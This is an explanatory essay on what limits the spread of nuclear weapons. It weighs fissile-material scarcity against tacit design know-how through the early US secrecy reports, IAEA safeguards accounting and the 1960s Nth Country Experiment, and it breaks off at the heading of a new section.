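# Know-how or fissile material: what limits the spread of nuclear weapons

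## What does a country need to make a nuclear weapon?

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and in a weapon this chain reaction takes about a millionth of a second. Very few materials can sustain it. Weapon builders use highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, both known as fissile material.

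The United States exploded the first nuclear device in July 1945. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested their own by 1964, India did so in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea followed later. Most observers believe Israel has nuclear weapons, though its government has never confirmed this. South Africa built a small number of weapons and then dismantled them, while Iraq and Libya spent years on programmes that never produced one. Few countries have built nuclear weapons in the roughly eighty years since the first test, and governments and scholars disagree about why.

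Writers on nuclear weapons agree more readily on what a programme requires than on what limits the spread of the weapons. *The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis, 2013, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*) gives a list that Dennis calls incomplete: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, and sites for building and testing.

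### From uranium ore to a delivered weapon

Every programme begins with uranium, which a state can mine or buy abroad. Many countries with no interest in weapons do the mining and industrial chemistry this stage requires. Natural uranium is of little direct use in a bomb because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic mass) that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238.

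One route is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more, and weapons usually use about 90%. Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes by their small difference in mass. Each machine achieves little, so a plant links many together. The state needs precision manufacturing, uranium in gas form, and technicians who can keep the machines running. Centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, which used hundreds or thousands of large compressors and, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), about sixty times as much power per square metre of plant. Enrichment also has a civilian use, since most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium. Wood and colleagues calculate that a country that paid three times the market price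 to enrich its own fuel would add less than 10% to the cost of its nuclear electricity. Yet a plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough HEU for dozens of weapons a year.

The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Operators then remove the irradiated fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which requires a heavily shielded plant and staff trained to handle intensely radioactive material. Reactors are also harder to hide than centrifuge plants, which use little electricity and give off little that an outsider could detect.

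Weaponisation, the work of turning fissile material into a device that explodes and can be delivered, requires different specialists: metallurgists, explosives and electronics experts, and theoretical and experimental physicists. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, underestimated its difficulty. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, recounts this and adds that Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

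Experienced weapons designers are scarce even in the richest programme. Dennis reports that American laboratories need roughly ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist as a weapons designer, and that the United States had only about fifty designers at the height of the Cold War. Those figures apply to refining an advanced arsenal, and a first, crude device requires less expertise.

Finally, a country needs a way to deliver the weapon. An aircraft can carry a bulky bomb, but a missile warhead must be small, light and able to survive the flight, so the choice of vehicle affects the weapon's design. Spending also continues after the first bomb, and Dennis estimates that merely maintaining nuclear weapons costs millions of dollars a year, if not billions.

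Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always relied on their own nationals and often sent the first generation abroad to train. Her main example is South Africa. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. When the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their services abroad, but according to Carrigan this exodus never happened.

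Her rule has exceptions. The reliable bearings in the Soviet centrifuge came from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, and American intelligence officers persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. That work led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and western Europe.

### What documents can and cannot pass on

Zippe also wrote a report, published in 1960, and Carrigan notes that its specifications helped Iraqi engineers decades later. Zippe thus passed on what he knew both by working in a laboratory and by writing down specifications, and the distinction between the two recurs throughout the argument about the spread of nuclear weapons.

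Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and send, as in a drawing or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has put into that form, and that perhaps nobody could. People gain it by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Mackenzie and Spinardi use the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain, and which no parent teaches with a list of instructions. In ordinary speech, "know-how" covers both.

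The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist working in Britain in the mid-twentieth century, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi feared that governments would try to plan science, and he argued that they could not, because so much scientific knowledge was held personally by working scientists and no ministry could take possession of it. Scholars have since used the concept without his politics to study how techniques move between laboratories.

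The best-known study of this kind is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Collins (1974). It is about a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was not large, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique came from.

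None of the people interviewed had made the laser work from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a group with a working laser, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it, and they often had to go back for more help. Two attempts failed when the laboratory relied on a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins explained one reason a circuit diagram was not enough to build the laser. Builders who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held a heavy component close to the electrode. Builders with only the diagram put the component on the bench, the natural place for it. This made the connecting wire too long, so the laser did not fire even though the diagram was correct. The successful laboratories did not always know which features mattered, so they could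 not have written them all down even if they had wanted to.

Scientists who knew how to build the laser were not always willing to share what they knew. One of the inventors' colleagues told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its writers have done the thing and never enough to let others do it. Part of what the British groups lacked was therefore explicit knowledge that others withheld. Collins also chose this case because it suited his argument. The field was new, so few of the scientists had learned the relevant skills as students. He did not claim that building the laser from documents was impossible, since a capable group might reinvent it.

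Engineers in an Iranian centrifuge workshop had to reinvent know-how they lacked. Carrigan recounts that they had the materials and plenty of information, but a significant number of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. They eventually traced the fault to technicians who had assembled the parts with bare hands. The problem probably set them back some weeks. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that seldom stops a weapons programme but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

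The amount of tacit knowledge that a task requires can also change over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on the one technician who could make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that replaces that skill.

### Which requirement sets the pace?

A country needs every item on Dennis's list to make a bomb, so a government cannot learn from the list alone which one to guard. The binding constraint, meaning the requirement that sets the pace, is more useful for deciding this, because only supplying more of that requirement shortens the project.

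The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon can differ even between two bombs in one programme, as it did in the Manhattan Project. The United States used its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, but it could not have had enough uranium-235 for another such weapon before January 1946, however many designers it employed. The plutonium bomb's main problem was its design. The planned method of setting off the explosion turned out not to work with plutonium, so Los Alamos had to devise another and test it in the New Mexico desert.

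One way to find the binding constraint is to look for cases in which a programme had one requirement and lacked another. If fissile material sets the pace, a good design should bring a country without material hardly any closer to a bomb, and a country that obtains material should get there soon afterwards. If skill sets the pace, purchased machinery should stand idle, and experienced people should be able to rebuild what they have lost. History offers an approximate case for each of four tests:

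- A design without material: the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified sources.
- Material without a design: Livermore itself, which soon after its foundation in 1952 tried out new kinds of weapon that nobody had yet made work, and whose first two tests failed.
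- Equipment without skill: Libya, which bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan with few people, if any, who could have used it.
- Skill without equipment: Britain after 1946, when an American law ended cooperation and left it with veterans of Los Alamos and no plants of its own.

None of these cases is a clean experiment. Livermore, for instance, had all of Los Alamos's documents, so it lacked proven designs only for the unusual weapons it wanted to build.

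### Four positions

International controls assume that fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Wood and colleagues call producing it the most difficult step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, designs its safeguards to detect a diversion of material early enough for governments to act. It measures the danger in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that could be enough for one bomb. Most efforts outside the inspection system have also targeted the supply of material. Dennis cites Israel's air raid on an Iraqi reactor and Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's enrichment plant.

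In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the skill of designers and engineers is also crucial, and that it can be lost. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, they argue, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later builder would have to rediscover much of the knowledge. Their research does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

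In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that management and politics matter most. He writes that at least half of the weapons projects states have launched since 1970 have failed for good, even though hardware and knowledge have spread. He blames rulers who interfere with their scientists and engineers and so destroy the professional spirit the work depends on. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American research institute, describes his contrast between China, where a gifted manager was free to run the project, and Yugoslavia, where poor organisation and emigration gradually weakened the effort.

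R. Scott Kemp, one of the three who wrote the 2008 centrifuge article, has since argued that technology no longer holds most states back. He says many countries could build fairly simple centrifuges, so whether a state has the bomb depends mainly on whether its government wants it. This is consistent with the article's opening sentence, because the hardest step in a project may still be one that most states could manage. If Kemp is right, export controls and inspections achieve less than their designers hoped, and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on addressing the security fears and ambitions that lead states to want them.

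## Why were international controls built around fissile material?

In the first months after Hiroshima, American officials had to decide which parts of the bomb project they could keep from other countries. They set out their thinking in two published documents. The Smyth Report of August 1945, an official history, disclosed much of the physics but little of the engineering. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed putting uranium mines and the plants that make fissile material under international ownership.

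### What the Smyth Report disclosed

Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote its official history, the *Smyth Report* (1945), and President Truman approved its release days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to judge nuclear policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication as a way to restrict further disclosure. So many people had worked on the bomb that complete secrecy was impossible, and an official account would set the limit of what any of them could say. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

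Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the test that Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's adviser, applied to each item. The item had to help readers understand the project or be useful to working scientists. Competent scientists had to know it already or be able to guess it once they knew that the bomb had worked. Finally, it had to either have no real bearing on bomb production or be something a team of fifteen could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

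Drafts of the Smyth Report covered the design work, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry, but reviewers cut almost all of this, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012). Most of what remained about Los Alamos was basic nuclear physics. Groves argued that an average scientist could do little with the metallurgy and chemistry anyway without materials he could not obtain. Smyth explained more generally in his closing chapter, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces as *General Summary*, that scientists around the world had known many of the principles by 1940, and that the time, effort and money had gone into turning them into industrial processes.

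In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth wrote that the great disclosure had been the explosion over Hiroshima, because it proved that a bomb could be made. He thought that after this, any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could make one eventually. He doubted that his report or Soviet spying had mattered much by comparison, and he considered a delay of a year or two unimportant. Smyth had an interest in defending his report, but the government's advisers had made a similar estimate in 1946.

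### The plan to own the dangerous plants

Those advisers were five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power corporation, chaired the group, which also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and three industrial executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the idea most people then had in mind, a treaty banning atomic weapons and enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

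Much of the work on atomic energy is the same for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of people running lawful plants. A single diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and they expected an agency that only policed atomic energy to fall behind on the technology.

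Controlling uranium could narrow the problem. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich deposits occurred only in special conditions. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's mines for uranium and for thorium, a metal from which reactors can breed fissile material. It would also run all enrichment plants and all reactors that made plutonium in quantity. Governments and companies could do the safer work, such as medical research and running small reactors.

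This ownership rule would spare inspectors the hardest part of their task, showing what a national mine or reactor was for, because only the Authority could lawfully have one. If anyone else had a mine, that alone would warn other governments early enough for them to respond.

In the final section of their report, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants described experience and know-how as a great part of America's superiority. But they treated theory separately from this tacit knowledge, and thought that disclosing it might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, thought the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise arm itself in five years.

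Explicit knowledge was therefore likely to spread whatever Washington did, and tacit knowledge would spread slowly even if Washington wanted to share it. An international body could not take custody of either. The consultants expected atomic secrecy to end once their plan was in full operation. They made an exception for research on atomic explosives, which they listed among the dangerous activities and reserved for the Authority.

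Some of the consultants' technical assumptions were less secure. They thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use enormous amounts of power, like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though they added that this was "not a law of nature". They also relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing fissile material with something that made it useless for bombs until a skilled team removed it. This approach was questioned almost at once. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release from that April, Groves called in Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered.

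The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it much weaker powers. States keep their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the IAEA inspects them, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. But the IAEA did inherit the 1946 focus on material.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

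Spending on the first bombs seems to support the focus on fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, drawing on the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, puts the project's cost through the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge accounted for $1.19 billion (63%) and Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium, for $390 million (21%). Los Alamos accounted for $74 million (4%).

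Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes that building the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced it. German physicists understood a good deal of the science during the war, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme, and Wellerstein thinks this mattered far more than any error in their theory.

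Cost shares are a poor measure of difficulty, however. The Americans were in a hurry and paid for several methods at once, including three kinds of enrichment plant and a set of heavy water plants built mainly as a back-up. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant rather than operations, and that plant could make material for many more bombs. The bill also leaves out what universities in America and Europe had already spent on educating the physicists. And a cheap requirement can still determine how soon a bomb is ready, as design did for the plutonium bomb.

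The cost shares also reflect 1940s technology. Gaseous diffusion was the largest single expense at Oak Ridge, and a country that enriches uranium with centrifuges would have different costs.

### Why material is easier to control than a design

Two claims support building controls around fissile material. The first is that it is hard to obtain, which the spending figures help to assess. The second is that governments can keep track of it, since inspectors can look for uranium in a way that they can't look for knowledge. The second claim would hold even if skill were harder to acquire than fissile material.

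| Property | Fissile material | Design information |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | It comes only from enrichment plants and reactors. | Physicists in many countries know the principles. |
| Countable | Inspectors can weigh and analyse it. | Nobody can count the people who know something. |
| Detectable | It is radioactive, and handling it leaves traces that inspectors can sample. | A drawing or a memory leaves no such trace. |
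| Costly to make | Each further kilogram takes more uranium and more work by the plant. | Another copy costs almost nothing. |
| Impossible to copy | Theft leaves the owner with less. | The owner still has the original and may not notice. |

Fissile material cannot be copied, which makes book-keeping possible: a thief must take the material itself, and the loss can show up in the accounts. The need for physical material also limits what a theft can achieve. A group with enough plutonium for one bomb needs the same amount again for a second, whereas one set of drawings can be used for any number of bombs.

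### How safeguards work

The IAEA's 2022 glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, sets a significant quantity at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs further enrichment before it is useful in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These planning figures allow for losses in processing, so they are not the minimum a bomb requires.

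Inspectors then audit each plant much as an accountant audits a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether measurement error could explain it. Cameras and seals help them check that nobody has moved material between visits.

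The method works best where material is in sealed, countable items such as fuel assemblies, and less well in large plants that handle liquids and powders. A plant that processed eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an annual uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors also have to detect missing material quickly. The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn a given material into bomb components, so it checks HEU and separated plutonium more often than low-enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) gives a goal of one month for detecting the loss of one significant quantity of HEU, and it told Iran in July 2025 that checks on its stock were already overdue. Even prompt detection only gives other governments a chance to act. If a state has already designed its weapon and made the other components, it may need very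 little time after taking the material.

Critics say the thresholds are too high. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, propose cutting the thresholds for plutonium and HEU by a factor of about eight. Lower thresholds would require inspectors to detect smaller losses, which is hardest in the plants where measurement is already least certain.

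In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

### Civilian stocks and hidden plants

Fissile material is less scarce than it was in 1946. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts declared civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, five tonnes more than a year earlier. That is roughly 47,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards. Countries had promised not to use the other 232 tonnes for military purposes.

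The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires comprehensive safeguards only of members without nuclear weapons, so the uninspected plutonium is in countries that already have them. The worry there is mainly theft. The problem is different in Japan, which has no weapons and whose plutonium is under safeguards, but which held 8.6 tonnes at home, more than a thousand significant quantities. A government in that position would already have the material if it decided to build a bomb.

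Small enrichment plants are a more serious difficulty for the 1946 reasoning. Accounting covers only the material that a state declares or inspectors discover, so a government could keep accurate books on its declared material while secretly mining uranium and enriching it in an undeclared centrifuge plant. The consultants had counted on separation plants staying large and conspicuous, but centrifuge plants can be small and inconspicuous. If Kemp is right that many countries could build simple centrifuges, this is the weakest point in the case for controlling material.

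The IAEA's main remedy is the additional protocol, an agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where it has declared no nuclear material. In 2025 the IAEA reported that 47 states had not yet brought one into force.

### Why governments kept design secrets anyway

Many of the scientists who advised on secrecy doubted its long-term value. According to Quist, a committee of senior Manhattan Project scientists led by Tolman advised Groves in November 1945 that close control of information might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country disastrously over twenty. In August 1946, a group of senior reviewers told Groves that the facts of nature could not stay classified for long.

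Congress nevertheless passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission judged that publication would do no harm. The category therefore covered how to produce fissile material as well as how to design bombs, and secrecy became one way to keep the material scarce.

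The act also barred exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In this sense, secrecy was the fallback for the international control the consultants had proposed. Congress later allowed some exceptions, but *42 USC 2161* still contains a similar condition.

Secrecy began as a stopgap. In his history *Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein writes that by the mid-1960s it was so embedded in American bureaucracy that it was hard to imagine anything different. According to a roundtable in RJISSF, he treats secrecy as a "regime" of ideas, activities and organisations that leaves some people knowing things and others not. The United States created the category of restricted data to protect its monopoly and later used it to slow the spread of weapons to other states, according to the Norwegian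 peace research institute PRIO. Wellerstein also observes, in a passage that Secrecy News (2021) quotes, that officials can release some information to keep the rest secret. Groves had used the Smyth Report in this way.

According to Secrecy News, the physicist Hans Bethe thought there was no real secret in the basic idea of the atomic bomb but that there was one in the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that gets part of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Smyth was less confident that such a secret could be kept, pointing out that the Soviet Union had quickly built a hydrogen bomb even though the United States had released no official information on it. The Soviet example is weak evidence about smaller countries, which could not have mounted an effort on that scale.

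Much of what officials still withhold is minor. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* interview that most of the blacked-out text he had recovered was boring engineering detail, such as the size of a nozzle. These details can still delay a builder, as the overlong wire did in the laser laboratories that Collins studied.

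## Can physicists design a bomb from open literature?

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether newcomers could design a bomb from unclassified sources. It started with two young physicists who knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons.

The name came from American intelligence analysts. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, they worried in the 1950s about which state would become the "4th country" with nuclear weapons, joining the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they spoke of an "Nth country" instead, because nobody knew how many more would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

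Historians know less about why Livermore took up the question. Nautilus credits the Pentagon, but the laboratory belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. Burr (2003) made this point in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation* when a newspaper called the experiment an Army project.

### The rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) names two technical problems for a state that wants a small stockpile: making the fissile material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with design. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, handled the technical correspondence with the participants and edited their results.

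The goal was a "credible" design with a "militarily significant yield", yield being the energy a weapon releases. Nobody gave the participants a number. The instructions said only that a few such weapons should give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". The other rules were stricter:

- The participants could use any unclassified source they found, but had to keep a record of each one.
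- They had to put every question about the work in writing and send it through a single contact to a committee of laboratory staff.
- They could request calculations and experiments, but had to specify exactly what they wanted.
- They were to assume that their country could make any material into any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the experiment.

The committee insisted on communicating in writing because a conversation can leak information through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", Frank explains in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). The National Security Archive published the report in January 2025, after government reviewers had cut most of it. Committee members also volunteered no information. Frank compares them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that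 the tourist is driving the wrong way.

The first two participants were David Dobson, who had studied radioactive decay at Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, a solid-state physicist from Illinois. Both had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, an Army officer whose doctorate was on liquid helium, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

Before their design was tested, Dobson and Selden wrote down what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics, though he had seen a chain reaction modeled with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken one course in experimental nuclear physics, taught by a Los Alamos veteran who spent part of an hour reminiscing about the war. Before his interview for Livermore, Selden tried to recall everything he knew about the subject, and he was puzzled that the interviewer did not mind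 how little it was.

The participants were hard to isolate inside a weapons laboratory. They wondered about a paperweight on a colleague's desk. A secretary hurried to collect seminar notices that had gone out before security review, so they realized the topic mattered. When another colleague began telling Dobson about thermonuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left. Dobson noted that such remarks were clues only because the speakers knew about weapons. The incidents left in the released text look minor, but reviewers removed the substance of others, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the participants got by accident.

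### Three years instead of one

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. By December 1965, after a year and a half, the designers had a complete first version and thought they needed another "month or two" of calculation. Those calculations changed their understanding so much that they needed another year. They later wrote that if they had known how long this would take, they would have handed in the first version.

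They submitted the final design in December 1966. Dobson and Pipkorn worked on it only part-time, so the total effort was about three person-years. Frank later estimated that almost half of this went on the final report and other paperwork, so the design itself may have taken less than two person-years. The designers were more hesitant to subtract the writing time, because writing the report had clarified their ideas.

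The rules caused some of the delay. Dobson and Selden spent a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the answers. Early on, they put off some requests and never made others because they did not want to look foolish to the senior staff who would read them. They later told audiences that a major part of the problem was "to come up with the right questions".

Their imaginary treasury would pay for only one fissile material, and they picked plutonium, which meant designing the more difficult type of bomb, the one the United States had used on Nagasaki. They wrote that they could have finished a uranium weapon much sooner, but they thought plutonium had better long-term prospects for their country and admitted that they found the problem more challenging and appealing. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, replied that a real government might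 care more about quick results.

### Would it have worked?

In April 1967 the committee tested the design on paper. Its members threw a party for the designers with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year giving briefings in the style of a television news programme to officials at the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and elsewhere.

Decades later, Dobson told journalists that Frank took the two men aside after their last briefing at Livermore and said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Dobson remembered learning the result only at the end of the tour, but according to the 1969 report by Dobson and colleagues, the laboratory gave the designers test results in April 1967. The Hiroshima remark comes from his memory alone, so this discrepancy is a reason to treat it with some caution.

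The reviewers were less impressed than Frank. Eby and Germain ran the design through Livermore's own computer programs, which the designers could not use, and got different values for two of the designers' figures. They also found the result so sensitive to some of the assumptions that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". Censors have removed most of their reasoning.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, concluded that nobody should cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. His "hunch" was that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

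The documents published in 2025 weaken one part of his case. Frank told officials in the briefings that the experiment's success was itself an unclassified fact, so someone at Livermore besides the designers did think it had succeeded. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo, Fulton (1967) likewise wrote that the three men had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design" and that this had fairly serious implications for arms control. But the memo is poor corroboration because Fulton was repeating what he had heard in a briefing. The claim of success still comes from the laboratory that ran the experiment, and Frank did not define success in the surviving text.

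Eby and Germain's surviving criticism is mostly about the size of the explosion, and doubts about the predicted yield don't rule out a nuclear explosion. The evidence fits a bomb that would probably have exploded, but with a yield nobody could have predicted well. That might satisfy a government that wanted to frighten a neighbour, but a military planner would want to know the yield more precisely.

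Wellerstein argues that since the Manhattan Project the hardest part of design has been gaining confidence that a weapon will work. American and Soviet designers gained it from thousands of test explosions, which they used to correct their calculations. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a thermonuclear weapon without one. A state could find out whether its bomb worked by exploding one, if it had enough plutonium to spare and did not mind other governments finding out.

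### What the plutonium would have cost

Livermore also estimated what an Nth country would have to build. In an appendix to Frank's report, C. R. Henry describes a weapons plant with about ten buildings and about 400 staff that could produce five to ten bombs a year. The buildings would be as cheap as possible and would not follow American safety practice in every detail.

Henry writes that making the plutonium would be the major expense. He gives $60 million, in the dollars of the time, as a typical price for a reactor and its processing plants, plus about $10 million a year to run them, including wages for several hundred people. Hanford had cost the United States several times as much, but it was far larger.

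Henry expected the weapons plant to run only one shift a day because plutonium production would be the "pacing process". Extra shifts would have had no plutonium to work on.

His estimate relies on generous assumptions. He based the price on published costs of power reactors and an American report on plutonium production, and he assumed the country would buy whatever equipment it could on the world market. He did not estimate how long the plants would take to build. He also assumed the country could find and train the hundreds of people it needed, which anyone who thinks a country's progress depends mainly on skill would challenge.

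### How far the result reaches

The designers had advantages that a small country might lack. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and he put these three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers, and the committee's experts stood in for the specialists who would have run experiments in a real programme. Frank insisted that the experts used only techniques from the open literature, but they were skilled enough to apply those techniques correctly, and a new programme would have to find people with that skill.

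Dobson and Selden listed two more advantages over Los Alamos, which any country would share. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read the research on explosives, shock waves and reactors published after 1945. Some of it came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. Los Alamos, however, had more people and some of the world's best physicists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Selden describing the method in an interview with the journalist Dan Stober: "You just go to the library and you start looking under all the subjects".

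In other ways a government would have had an easier time. It could hire more than three people, let them talk to each other's specialists, and send them abroad to train, which Carrigan found most successful programmes did. Frank thought the designers had missed the feedback they would have got from defending their ideas to equally talented colleagues. They also could not learn from building parts, which they thought made their final design harder to prepare than one for a real test. The need for three excellent physicists is therefore not much of an obstacle for a state.

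It matters more for terrorists. Selden thought a terrorist group with great technical skill and a lot of resources could possibly build a bomb. Wellerstein considers the experiment useless as evidence on this, because terrorists might accept a much smaller explosion and would have no reason to attempt such a complicated design.

Frank opened the briefings by describing the popular post-war belief that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding "much more difficult" to transfer and at least as important to a design programme. The National Security Archive takes him to mean tacit knowledge.

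The experiment supports part of what he said. The designers did not expect their last year of calculation to bring them to what they called "a completely new level of understanding", so at least some of their understanding came from doing the work. Yet they gained it without a teacher, in a few person-years. Theoretical tacit knowledge may be hard to pass on but possible to develop again without much work. The skills of shaping metal or casting explosives may be different, but the rules of the experiment kept the designers from needing them.

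The experiment is commonly read in two ways. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003) takes it to show that three newcomers "could design a working atom bomb". Nautilus goes further and concludes that access to fissile material, not scientific know-how, limited the spread of the weapons. Wellerstein answers that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without being killed. Dennis's list of requirements supports this, since the designers did the work of only a few of the people on it.

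The readings agree that designing a bomb on paper would not delay a capable state for long, and the experiment is good evidence for that. But its rules removed the problems of obtaining plutonium and working with it, so the result cannot show which is the greater obstacle. Henry's single shift supports the case for material better than the design does.

American officials continued to keep design information secret. The designers' work became restricted data as they wrote it, and the Energy Department still withholds their bibliography, although every item on it was open literature. The department has also redacted Dobson and Selden's answer when someone at the briefings asked what they would now tell their spies to steal.

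## How much time did the Soviet Union and Britain save by knowing the American design?

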